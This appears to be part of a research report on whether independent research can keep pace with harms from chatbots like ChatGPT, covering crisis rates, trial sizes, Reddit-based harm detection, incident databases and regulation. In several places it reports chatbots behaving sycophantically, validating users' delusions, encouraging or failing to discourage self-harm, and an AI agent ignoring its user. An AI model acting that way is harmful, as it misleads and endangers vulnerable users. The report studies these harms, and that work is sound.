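| Sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
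| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the rates haven't changed since October 2025, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. ChatGPT hasn't necessarily harmed any of these people, and classifier errors could change the numbers greatly.

OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 3 billion messages a day, that is 300,000 messages.

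Sharma and colleagues likewise point out that low rates mean meaningful absolute numbers at this scale. They found severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality in 1 in 1,300 conversations, or about 77,000 in every 100 million. Their rates can't be converted into numbers of people, because they counted conversations and one person may have dozens.

Percentages and head counts are useful for different decisions. The percentage, which is tiny, is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to use ChatGPT, while a health ministry deciding how many crisis counsellors to train needs the head count.

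### How old the findings are

OpenAI began rolling out a sycophantic update on a Thursday in April 2025 and started withdrawing it the following Monday. No university could have designed a trial, obtained ethical approval and recruited volunteers in that time. Only a study that was already running could have produced independent evidence on how that version affected people.

Most versions last longer. These are some of the studies this report relies on:

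| Study | What it examined | Date of the data | Published | Still on offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | Voice conversations with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o | Late 2024 | March 2025 | No, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2025 or earlier | Preprint in 2025, journal in 2026 | No, for the same reason |
| Kirk and colleagues, on warmth | Llama-3.1-70B with added steering | 2025 or earlier | 2025 | Yes, anyone can download Llama |
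| Sharma and colleagues | Claude | One week in December 2025 | January 2026 | Yes, but with newer models |
| Rowe and colleagues | Reddit posts about many AI tools | January 2025 to June 2026 | October 2026 | Depends on the tool |
| *ImpactBench* | Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra | 2026 | October 2026 | OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra by then |

Researchers who work from existing records can publish quickly. Sharma and colleagues published within about two months of the conversations they studied, and Rowe and colleagues within four months of the last Reddit post they studied. Simulated tests are also quick, but *ImpactBench* still came out just after OpenAI had moved to its next generation of models.

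Trials with volunteers are slower. The volunteers often take part for only three or four weeks, and the rest of the time goes on design, recruitment, analysis and review. The main randomised trials of flattery, by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, both used GPT-4o. The complaint is literally true of these trials, because ChatGPT no longer offers that model.

If a harm takes a year to develop, researchers have to wait a year to see it, however much money or computing power they have. The two rounds of the survey of Character.AI users were about a year apart. The service may well change several times during such a study, which makes it hard to attribute a harm to any one version. But users experience the same changes, so studying the product as it changes is more realistic than studying a fixed version for a year.

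The kind of product people use can also change. At its September 2026 event, OpenAI introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, and by December it was giving paying users around the world an always-on agent called Dots. A trial in which people type to a chatbot for ten minutes a day is much less informative about software that keeps working when they are away. Someone who never has a long conversation with such an agent might still lose the habit of making decisions.

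### Rare harms need very large studies

For severe harms, size is often a bigger obstacle than speed. Take OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07%. The chance that any one user shows no sign is 0.9993, so the chance that none of *n* users does is 0.9993 multiplied by itself *n* times. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 4,300. A study therefore needs about 4,300 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate.)

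The trials described in this report were smaller than that. If their volunteers had resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, the 981-person trial with MIT would have had about a 50% chance of including at least one case in a given week. The four-week, 2,028-person trial of warm and cold models would have had a 76% chance.

Seeing one case doesn't show what caused it, either. For that, a researcher has to compare two groups, such as people with an old version of a model and people with a new one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

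*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual convention of accepting a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the new version doubles the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, *n* is about 33,600 people in each group, with roughly 24 cases expected in one and 47 in the other. That is 67,200 people in total, 33 times as many as in the trial of warm and cold models.

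Smaller increases are much harder to detect but still affect a lot of people:

| Rise from 0.07% | People needed per group | Extra people each week among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 33,600 | 840,000 |
| Up by a half | 112,000 | 420,000 |
| Up by a fifth | 616,000 | 168,000 |

These numbers are correct only if the researcher can identify every case correctly. If a classifier also wrongly flagged one healthy user in 200, detecting a doubling would take about 193,000 people per group instead of 33,600. The false alarms would be equally common in both groups, so they wouldn't create a false difference, but they would make a real one harder to detect.

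OpenAI could realistically run a trial with 616,000 people in each group, which a university could not. The two groups together would be about a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users, and the company already gives new versions to a small share of users before a full release. It could count warning signs among those users without giving anyone a version they wouldn't have received anyway.

Milder and more common effects are easier to study. Detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2 in how satisfied people are with their social lives takes about 400 people per group, which many university departments can afford. Independent researchers can therefore keep pace with some kinds of interaction harm. They can measure slight shifts in what ordinary people feel and intend, but they have little hope of learning from a trial whether an update makes psychosis a fifth more common.

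### Heavy use also produces data

A billion users produce a lot of evidence. Sharma and colleagues drew 1.5 million conversations from one week, which would have been impossible with a less popular product. Logs of that size contain thousands of rare events that would never turn up in a laboratory. The study's speed is also evidence that research on harms doesn't always have to lag by years.

Companies benefit from this because they have the logs and can also randomly assign users to different versions, which reveals causes that logs alone can't.

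Independent researchers usually have neither advantage. Two of the four main researchers on the disempowerment study had affiliations outside Anthropic, at ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, so outsiders can take part. But Anthropic holds the logs, and outsiders will need its permission to repeat the study. Anthropic therefore controls much of the evidence for regulation that would affect it.

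OpenAI does publish some figures on how people use ChatGPT, in *Signals individual data*, which anyone can download. The October 2026 update included messages from the month before, so the data is recent. It sorts messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, wants something done, or is expressing views or feelings without asking for anything. It also breaks use down by country, by age for users who have given theirs, and by whether users' first names are typically masculine or feminine.

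A researcher could use these data to see whether people in a given age group are expressing their feelings to ChatGPT more than they did a year ago. The published charts and breakdowns don't show whether those people were lonely, how long their conversations lasted or what ChatGPT replied. The data help independent researchers keep up with how people use ChatGPT, which they could barely do in 2023, but include almost no information about what happens to users afterwards.

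### What outlives a model

A finding that flattery from AI harms people depends on both how the model behaves and how people react. Findings about the model's behavior, such as how often it flatters, go out of date quickly. When people asked for relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Findings about people's reactions should last longer, because an update to ChatGPT doesn't change how it feels to be told you were right in an argument with your brother. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a flattering reply influenced people just as much when they thought a human had written it, so the effect is unlikely to depend on the model's version.

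Trials that used GPT-4o therefore still have some value after the model is retired. A developer can rerun an inexpensive test to measure how much a new model flatters people, then use the older trials to judge whether that much flattery matters.

There are limits to this. People's reactions may change as they get used to chatbots. In the four-week trial, for instance, participants' early preference for warm models over cold ones had shrunk considerably by the twentieth session. Models can also respond differently to the same features. When Jain and colleagues gave models a short profile of the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 became more agreeable but GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly, so testing only Gemini and Claude would have led to the wrong conclusion about ChatGPT.

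Some study designs remain useful as new models come out. Kirk and colleagues measured people's attachment to AI at five levels of warmth and scored 100 models on the same warmth scale. A tester can score a new model's warmth and use their results to estimate how attached people would become to it. The estimate could be wrong if the model differs in other ways, such as by speaking aloud, but this approach is much better than starting again with every release.

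This objection to the outpacing argument holds for independent researchers as much as for companies. Anyone can read a published trial and apply its results. Independent researchers can also work with open models, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama. A university could repeat that experiment on the same model in ten years, whereas OpenAI decides how long GPT-4o remains available.

### Cheaper analysis

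AI is also making research faster. Rowe and colleagues had a cheap Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, search 5.7 million Reddit posts from 1,000 forums for descriptions of harm from AI. It found 575,000 such posts, summarised them and sorted them into 47 kinds of harm. A team of human readers would have needed years to do this. The method can pick up a new complaint, such as grief over a discontinued AI companion, while people are still posting about it.

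The results are less accurate than they first appear. Two researchers checked 100 posts, half of which the model had flagged, and found that 70% of the flagged posts described harm from AI. The paper also reports that the model caught 97% of the posts it should have caught, but that figure comes from this evenly split sample. The full collection may have as many as nine unflagged posts for each flagged one. One of the 50 unflagged posts in the sample described harm that the model had missed. If the model missed the same share of unflagged posts throughout the collection, it caught closer to 80% overall. One miss is far too few for a firm estimate, but 97% is probably too high.

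A post about harm isn't proof of harm, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Analysing posts can show researchers where to look sooner than a survey of experts could. It can't replace a trial, because the slow part is waiting for people to change.

Independent researchers can use these tools too. A small team with a modest budget can now sort hundreds of thousands of public posts, or a few thousand chats that users have donated. But getting the material remains difficult for people without the connections this study's researchers had. Google employed most of them, and they used an existing Reddit archive run by an organisation with which some of them are affiliated. Rowe and colleagues plan to release their summaries of the posts, which would help.

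### Earlier alarms

The argument that use is outpacing research depends on harms accumulating while researchers work. Past fears about technology give some reason to doubt this. In 1954, US senators held hearings on whether comic books were turning children into delinquents. People later had similar worries about television and video games, and each time researchers largely started over.

The long argument about teenagers and screens is the closest precedent. Many studies found that teenagers who used digital technology more were slightly less happy, and alarming headlines followed. Researchers later analysed the same large surveys using every method they could justify, and the typical link was close to zero. Wearing glasses was more strongly linked to lower wellbeing than using technology was.

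*From social media to artificial intelligence*, an opinion article about research on children and adolescents, says that methodological problems led people to misunderstand the harms of social media, and that researchers should address those problems as they begin to study AI. Speed alone is not enough, since a rushed survey of chatbot users could easily repeat the mistakes of the screen-time studies.

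An average effect near zero doesn't show that a technology is harmless, though, because it can hide a small group who are badly affected. In the logs of ChatGPT's heaviest users, warning signs are concentrated in a few people. Some past alarms were also justified. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but it stayed on sale for most of the century. Companies have an obvious interest in citing false alarms, such as the one over comic books, and leaving out cases like leaded petrol.

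Research on chatbots has also started better than research on screens did. Early work on teenagers and screens relied heavily on surveys that asked about screen time and mood only once. Four years after ChatGPT's release, researchers have already completed several randomised trials with around a thousand people or more. These trials found small effects on trust, attachment and willingness to apologise, and mostly none on mental health over three or four weeks. The findings don't justify a panic, and researchers produced them too quickly to support the claim that science can't keep up at all. But all of these trials were too small to reveal much about the rarest harms, and too short to rule out harms that develop slowly.

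## Can harms be found faster, and who has to look for them?

A trial of a new chatbot takes months, but users may complain about it online the day it is released. Rowe and colleagues studied what researchers could learn from these complaints.

### What Reddit users complain about

The researchers first built a filter. They labelled 124 Reddit posts by hand, wrote instructions telling a language model how to recognise a post about harm from AI, and revised the instructions where the model made mistakes. They tried the filter on a sample of posts from all active forums in May and June 2026, kept the 1,000 forums where such posts were most common, and labelled 310 more posts to refine it. The final version selected the 575,000 posts mentioned earlier from 5.7 million written in the 18 months to June 2026.

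An estimated 70% of these posts actually describe harm from AI, but that estimate comes from a check of only 50 posts, so the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. If 70% is right, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong in the collection. Rowe and colleagues deliberately made the filter loose so that it wouldn't discard unfamiliar kinds of complaint.

They also wanted categories that came from users instead of experts. The model summarised each post and listed its problems as short phrases, about five to a post, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement". It then merged similar phrases, 200 at a time, until 43,000 were left, and arranged the 20,000 most common into a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Finally, it gave each original post every label that fitted.

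Two researchers checked 60 posts and found that 89% of the labels were right. Before discussing their differences, though, they agreed with each other only 72% of the time, so the result depends a good deal on interpretation. The model may also have generated the categories from only part of the data. The paper reports 1.6 million phrases. At about five per post, these would come from some 327,000 posts, the number in a twelve-month version of the dataset. If those were the first twelve months, a harm that first appeared in 2026 was less likely to get its own category.

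Nearly half of the posts (45%) carry a label for general frustration, such as annoyance at a paywall. Psychological distress accounts for 14%, and most of those posts fall into four subcategories:

| Subcategory | Posts | Share of the 575,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about AI and the future | 40,959 | 7.1% |
| Addiction, dependency and over-reliance | 19,100 | 3.3% |
| Grief over a companion that was withdrawn or changed | 8,477 | 1.5% |
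| Severe mental health crises and self-harm | 5,393 | 0.9% |

Someone can be anxious about AI taking their job without ever having used AI. The other three subcategories are closer to interaction harms, and they contain at most 33,000 posts, under 6% of the collection.

To see what the users' categories added, two researchers compared them with the 24 types of risk in a well-known expert taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Reddit version fully covered 13 of the 24, partly covered eight, and missed three: environmental damage, the concentration of power, and the welfare of AI systems themselves. It also had categories the experts' version lacked, including pay algorithms that gig workers consider unfair, products that train on their users' data without proper consent, extra work for staff when managers adopt AI too early, and grief for lost companions.

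One of the partial matches was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The Reddit taxonomy covers people who can't stop using a chatbot and people whose AI agent ignores them, but it has no specific category for people who gradually stop making their own decisions. This gap is serious for interaction harms but unsurprising, because people don't post about changes in themselves that they haven't noticed.

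Grief was the clearest discovery. Posts about it jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first removed GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller jumps followed Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s in October 2025 and its withdrawal of older models the next spring. One user wrote that their grief "lives in a little corner of my heart". Another, who didn't want an AI friend, missed the old model's tone and resented being called delusional for it. Rowe and colleagues suggest that companies give notice, phase models out gradually and let people keep their old chats.

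### From months to days?

Rowe and colleagues say that their method cuts the time to detect a harm from months to days. Their best evidence is that posts about grief rose within days of each withdrawal. But they found this in an archive in the summer of 2026, about a year after the first big jump. A monitor running in August 2025 could have detected the jump at the time. OpenAI hardly needed one, though, because users protested so loudly that it temporarily brought GPT-4o back.

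A harder test would be a harm that isn't tied to a launch date, such as that of the student with the companion from the beginning of this report. Students drift away from their friends in different weeks and for different apparent reasons, and those who are content don't complain, so there would be no spike.

The rise in posts about harm over the 18 months may also partly reflect how the forums were chosen. The researchers take the rise as a sign of wider use and more harm, but they selected the 1,000 forums by how common such posts were in the final two months. A forum that was quiet in 2025 but full of complaints in spring 2026 would have been included, while one that was full of complaints in 2025 but quiet by spring 2026 might not have been. Some rise would therefore appear even if complaints across Reddit had stayed level.

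How much a post reveals about causes depends on the harm. If someone mourns a chatbot the week it disappears and gives that as the reason, there is little doubt about the cause. But a user who writes that a chatbot has left them isolated may have been isolated before they started using it.

The method could also miss harms because Reddit's user base is skewed and the researchers didn't systematically check how well the model worked in languages other than English. A harm concentrated among elderly widowers or Burmese speakers could grow for years without being detected. The same method works on app reviews or support tickets, and searching them would be cheap, since the model fees for the whole project came to about $3,500.

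### Counting incidents

Incident databases are an older way to track harms. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a larger database that uses language models to collect incidents from the news, and it had passed 17,000 incidents by August 2026. An entry can appear days to months after the event.

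Most entries begin as news stories, so the databases reflect what journalists tend to cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that they over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that the databases favour sudden, dramatic events over slow and diffuse ones.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, used three such databases to study 1,331 incidents involving children. One case is a 14-year-old who talked to a Character.AI persona for several months before he died by suicide in 2024. They point out that no single message in such a relationship has to cross a safety threshold. The case is in the databases because he died, and the researchers recorded the harm as loss of life. A boy in the same situation who survived but lost touch with his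 friends would probably not have made the news.

Raw counts can also mislead about trends, because they combine how dangerous a product is, how many people use it and how much journalists cover it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for American users who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
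| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |

By these estimates, the number of bad conversations rose by about 70%, much less than the sixfold rise in entries, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. A user in distress would have been safer with a chatbot in 2025 than in 2024, even though more people were harmed or at risk.

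These estimates are less reliable than they look. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's weekly rate from October 2025 to both years, so the tripling of conversations comes only from growth in the number of users. They based the share of bad replies on OpenAI's tests of deliberately difficult conversations, so the real numbers of bad conversations are probably much lower. When they allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown while chatbots became safer.

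The databases contributed almost nothing to the estimates except a minimum. Researchers need surveys and data from the companies to estimate harms this private, as Mengesha and colleagues conclude.

### Letting people report for themselves

Orben and Matias want governments or charities to set up public registries where people can report harm from technology, as they already can for polluted rivers, so that finding a harm doesn't have to depend on a journalist. They also want existing records, such as those of deaths and domestic violence, to include whether AI or another digital technology was involved.

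A small registry of this kind already exists. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected 237 accounts of harm to mental health between August 2025 and February 2026, and researchers at King's College London could use 185 of them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusional beliefs and that the chatbot had validated those beliefs in about half of these cases.

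Only 86 of the accounts collected through the web form included a date, but most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. During that period, OpenAI released its sycophantic update and gave ChatGPT a memory that spanned conversations. Use was also growing, so the dates don't prove that either change was responsible. Still, anyone with access to the logs now has a specific few months in which to check whether either was.

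It also matters who fills in the form. Ninety of the accounts came from relatives, partners and friends, and the share mentioning a loss of insight was 38 percentage points higher among these than among first-hand accounts. People with delusions may not recognise them as such, but the gap may also reflect relatives reporting only the worst cases. Even so, a registry that accepted reports only from users would miss many of the people who are most important to identify.

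Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, has taken up a related idea. Its *Bad If True* describes a public list of possible harms that would be serious if confirmed. Entries would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. Scientists could cite the list when applying for funding, and companies would get early warning that a feature might be causing harm. Such a list suits chatbots well because each user gets a different product. Ten people with the same odd experience might each think they were the only one, and a laboratory test might never reproduce it.

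Users can start auditing a system before anyone has been hurt. They deliberately test it, compare findings with each other and report them to the developer. For example, a group could ask for the same career advice under male and female names and see whether the answers differ. Developers tend to come from a narrow range of backgrounds, so outsiders may notice problems that developers wouldn't.

This works best when the harm is visible in a reply. Cha, who also proposed letting users mark harmful replies, wants audits to follow people's use of a personalised system over time, because the same reply can come to seem harmful later. That would catch more harms, but people can't easily audit their own judgement while it is changing. Someone close to them, such as a flatmate they have stopped inviting out, might be better able to notice the change.

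### Testing remedies before the proof is in

Reports from the public can justify suspecting a harm but seldom settle whether it is real. Scientists usually look for causal evidence before they test remedies, and this process can take many years. The University of Cambridge's account of Orben and Matias's paper describes an alternative they call "minimum viable evidence". Policymakers and researchers would agree on a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy, and would keep studying the harm while the tests ran.

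Suppose a registry receives 200 reports from people who talk to a chatbot late into the night and can't cope at work the next day. A panel might decide that this justifies a trial in which half the users get a reminder to stop after an hour. If those users sleep longer than the rest, the trial has shown both that the reminder works and that the long sessions were making people sleep less. Orben also argues that testing an intervention can help pinpoint a harm.

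How much evidence is enough depends on what acting would cost. As a simple rule, a step is worth taking if

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the suspected harm is real, *B* is the benefit of dealing with it if it is, and *C* is the cost of the step. With invented numbers, let the benefit be 20 units. A small trial that costs 1 unit is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the harm is real. Imposing the remedy on every user might cost 8 units, and that would need a chance of more than 40%. A 10% suspicion would then justify a trial but not a law.

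If 20 suspected harms each had a 10% chance of being real, about 18 would be false alarms. Briefly testing a reminder for each of those 18 would do little damage, but some remedies are themselves harmful. After Character.AI restricted under-18s, posts from people grieving for their companions increased. If a company takes away a companion because of a false alarm, its users suffer the loss and gain no protection.

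Orben and Matias would also lower the standard further for a company that obstructs independent research and keeps its own safety tests secret. This is the cleverest part of the proposal, because withholding data, which now protects a company from regulation, would instead make it easier for others to act.

But a company that can refuse to share its logs can also refuse to let outsiders test a reminder in its product. They could test the reminder on an open model instead, but the result might not apply to ChatGPT. Otherwise, the threat works only if a regulator can order the company to run the test. Small companies might also look secretive because they have no research staff.

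Somebody also has to set the standard. Orben and Matias suggest panels of affected people or of the general public, or "science courts" of experts who make rapid assessments. But experts may not agree. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) points out that professional science organisations have reached different conclusions about social media and teenagers' mental health, and have recommended different policies. A science court's conclusions about chatbots could easily depend on who sat on it.

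### Who holds the data

Companies can shape the evidence without faking anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how, using examples mostly from social media. A company can publish the studies that make it look good and withhold the rest. It can also fund academics who work honestly but whose methods already tend to produce results it likes.

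A company can also choose the rules for what counts as a finding. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to wellbeing, they used a lenient standard, accepting a result if chance alone would produce one as large less than 10% of the time. A study of the 2020 US election, done with outside academics, was stricter. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Chance alone would produce an effect that large 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers therefore treated the effect as not significant, though it would have met the standard Meta used for benefits. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, but it can mislead readers if a company does it only when looking for harm.

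The problem remains even when companies work with outside researchers. Academics who joined a data-sharing scheme with Facebook waited almost two years for the data, and learned only after publishing several papers that it left out nearly half of the users with known political preferences. During the election study, Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the published papers didn't at first disclose. An AI company could similarly change its model during a trial, and the researchers might never find out.

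Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that volunteers in social media trials often give up a platform for only a few weeks, while the suspected harms take years to develop and may not reverse so quickly. The chatbot trials that lasted three or four weeks have a similar limitation, whoever funded them. A company could get reassuring results without dishonesty by funding only short trials.

To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic have published unflattering findings, such as the number of users in crisis and users' approval of potentially disempowering conversations. But outsiders can't tell what else the two companies have measured. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals require independent ethical approval for company experiments, perhaps with a public register of studies. A register would at least show how many studies were never published.

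They also want fuller disclosure of funding. On its research blog, Meta names more than a thousand people it has supported, but the researchers found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged money from the company. The comparison is rough, since some of those people may have published nothing and others a great deal. Chatbot research has similar ties. Two of the researchers who analysed the Human Line Project's accounts have declared funding from OpenAI for unrelated work on mental health.

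Privacy is the best reason for companies to keep conversations to themselves, but they already use classifiers to count warning signs without reading the chats. An outside researcher could write the instructions for a classifier, and the company could run it and return the counts. The researcher could then investigate their own questions without seeing any messages, but would still have to trust the company to use the right data unless an auditor could check.

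The outside assessors whom some laboratories began admitting in late 2026 could do that checking, if their terms allow it. An assessor who sees only the model and its test results can confirm that the company tested for emotional reliance, but would need access to logs, or to experiments the company runs on live traffic, to learn how the product affects its users. That work calls for psychologists and epidemiologists, because knowing how to assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack isn't much preparation for it.

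### What companies must test and report

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would voluntarily add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for future models. Its standard mental health tests previously covered suicide and self-harm.

The test evaluates the model's replies. In an example from OpenAI, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes talking to it easier. That is a sensible reply, and a model that gives it is probably safer than one that doesn't, but the test can't show whether the user calls a friend afterwards. OpenAI also writes the rules, runs the test and can drop it at any time.

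The law requires less than one might expect. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the main duties in Europe and the duties on developers of the most advanced models in the United States. The details of California's chatbot laws come from *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (Levi, McTigue and Slawe, 2025) and *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

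| Law | What companies must measure, report or disclose |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on incidents | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems or general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, on monitoring | Data on how those systems and models perform after release, by a method the company chooses |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, for a handful of developers |
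| California's SB 243, signed in 2025 | To users, that they are talking to a companion chatbot; to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, an annual report |
| California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026 | Every user's age, unless the company gives everyone the protections meant for minors |

In the EU, incident reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues say the definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. A student's gradual loss of touch with friends would be very unlikely to qualify. A company's duty to monitor its products after release could cover such a case, but only if the company decided to look for it.

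California's SB 243 requires companion platforms to have a protocol for identifying and responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm (Governor of California, 2025). The law as signed in 2025 also requires annual reports from July 2027, which must include how many times the company referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the chatbot gets better at noticing distress, or if more people use it. Like a raw count of incidents, it can't be converted to a rate without the number of users.

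Under SB 1119, companies that choose to determine users' ages could report warning signs separately for teenagers, which few do now. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the bills signed that day also limit chatbot sessions. Researchers could test this remedy at little expense by comparing young people in California with those in states that have no limit.

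China's internet regulator took a more direct approach in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The rules would require providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the product, and to step in if they find extreme distress or addiction. Most other rules don't require companies to measure dependence. But a company can do so only by monitoring its users' feelings closely, which some people would find worse than the dependence.

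In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The order required them to describe any testing they did, but not to do more. Their answers go to the commission, which doesn't have to publish them.
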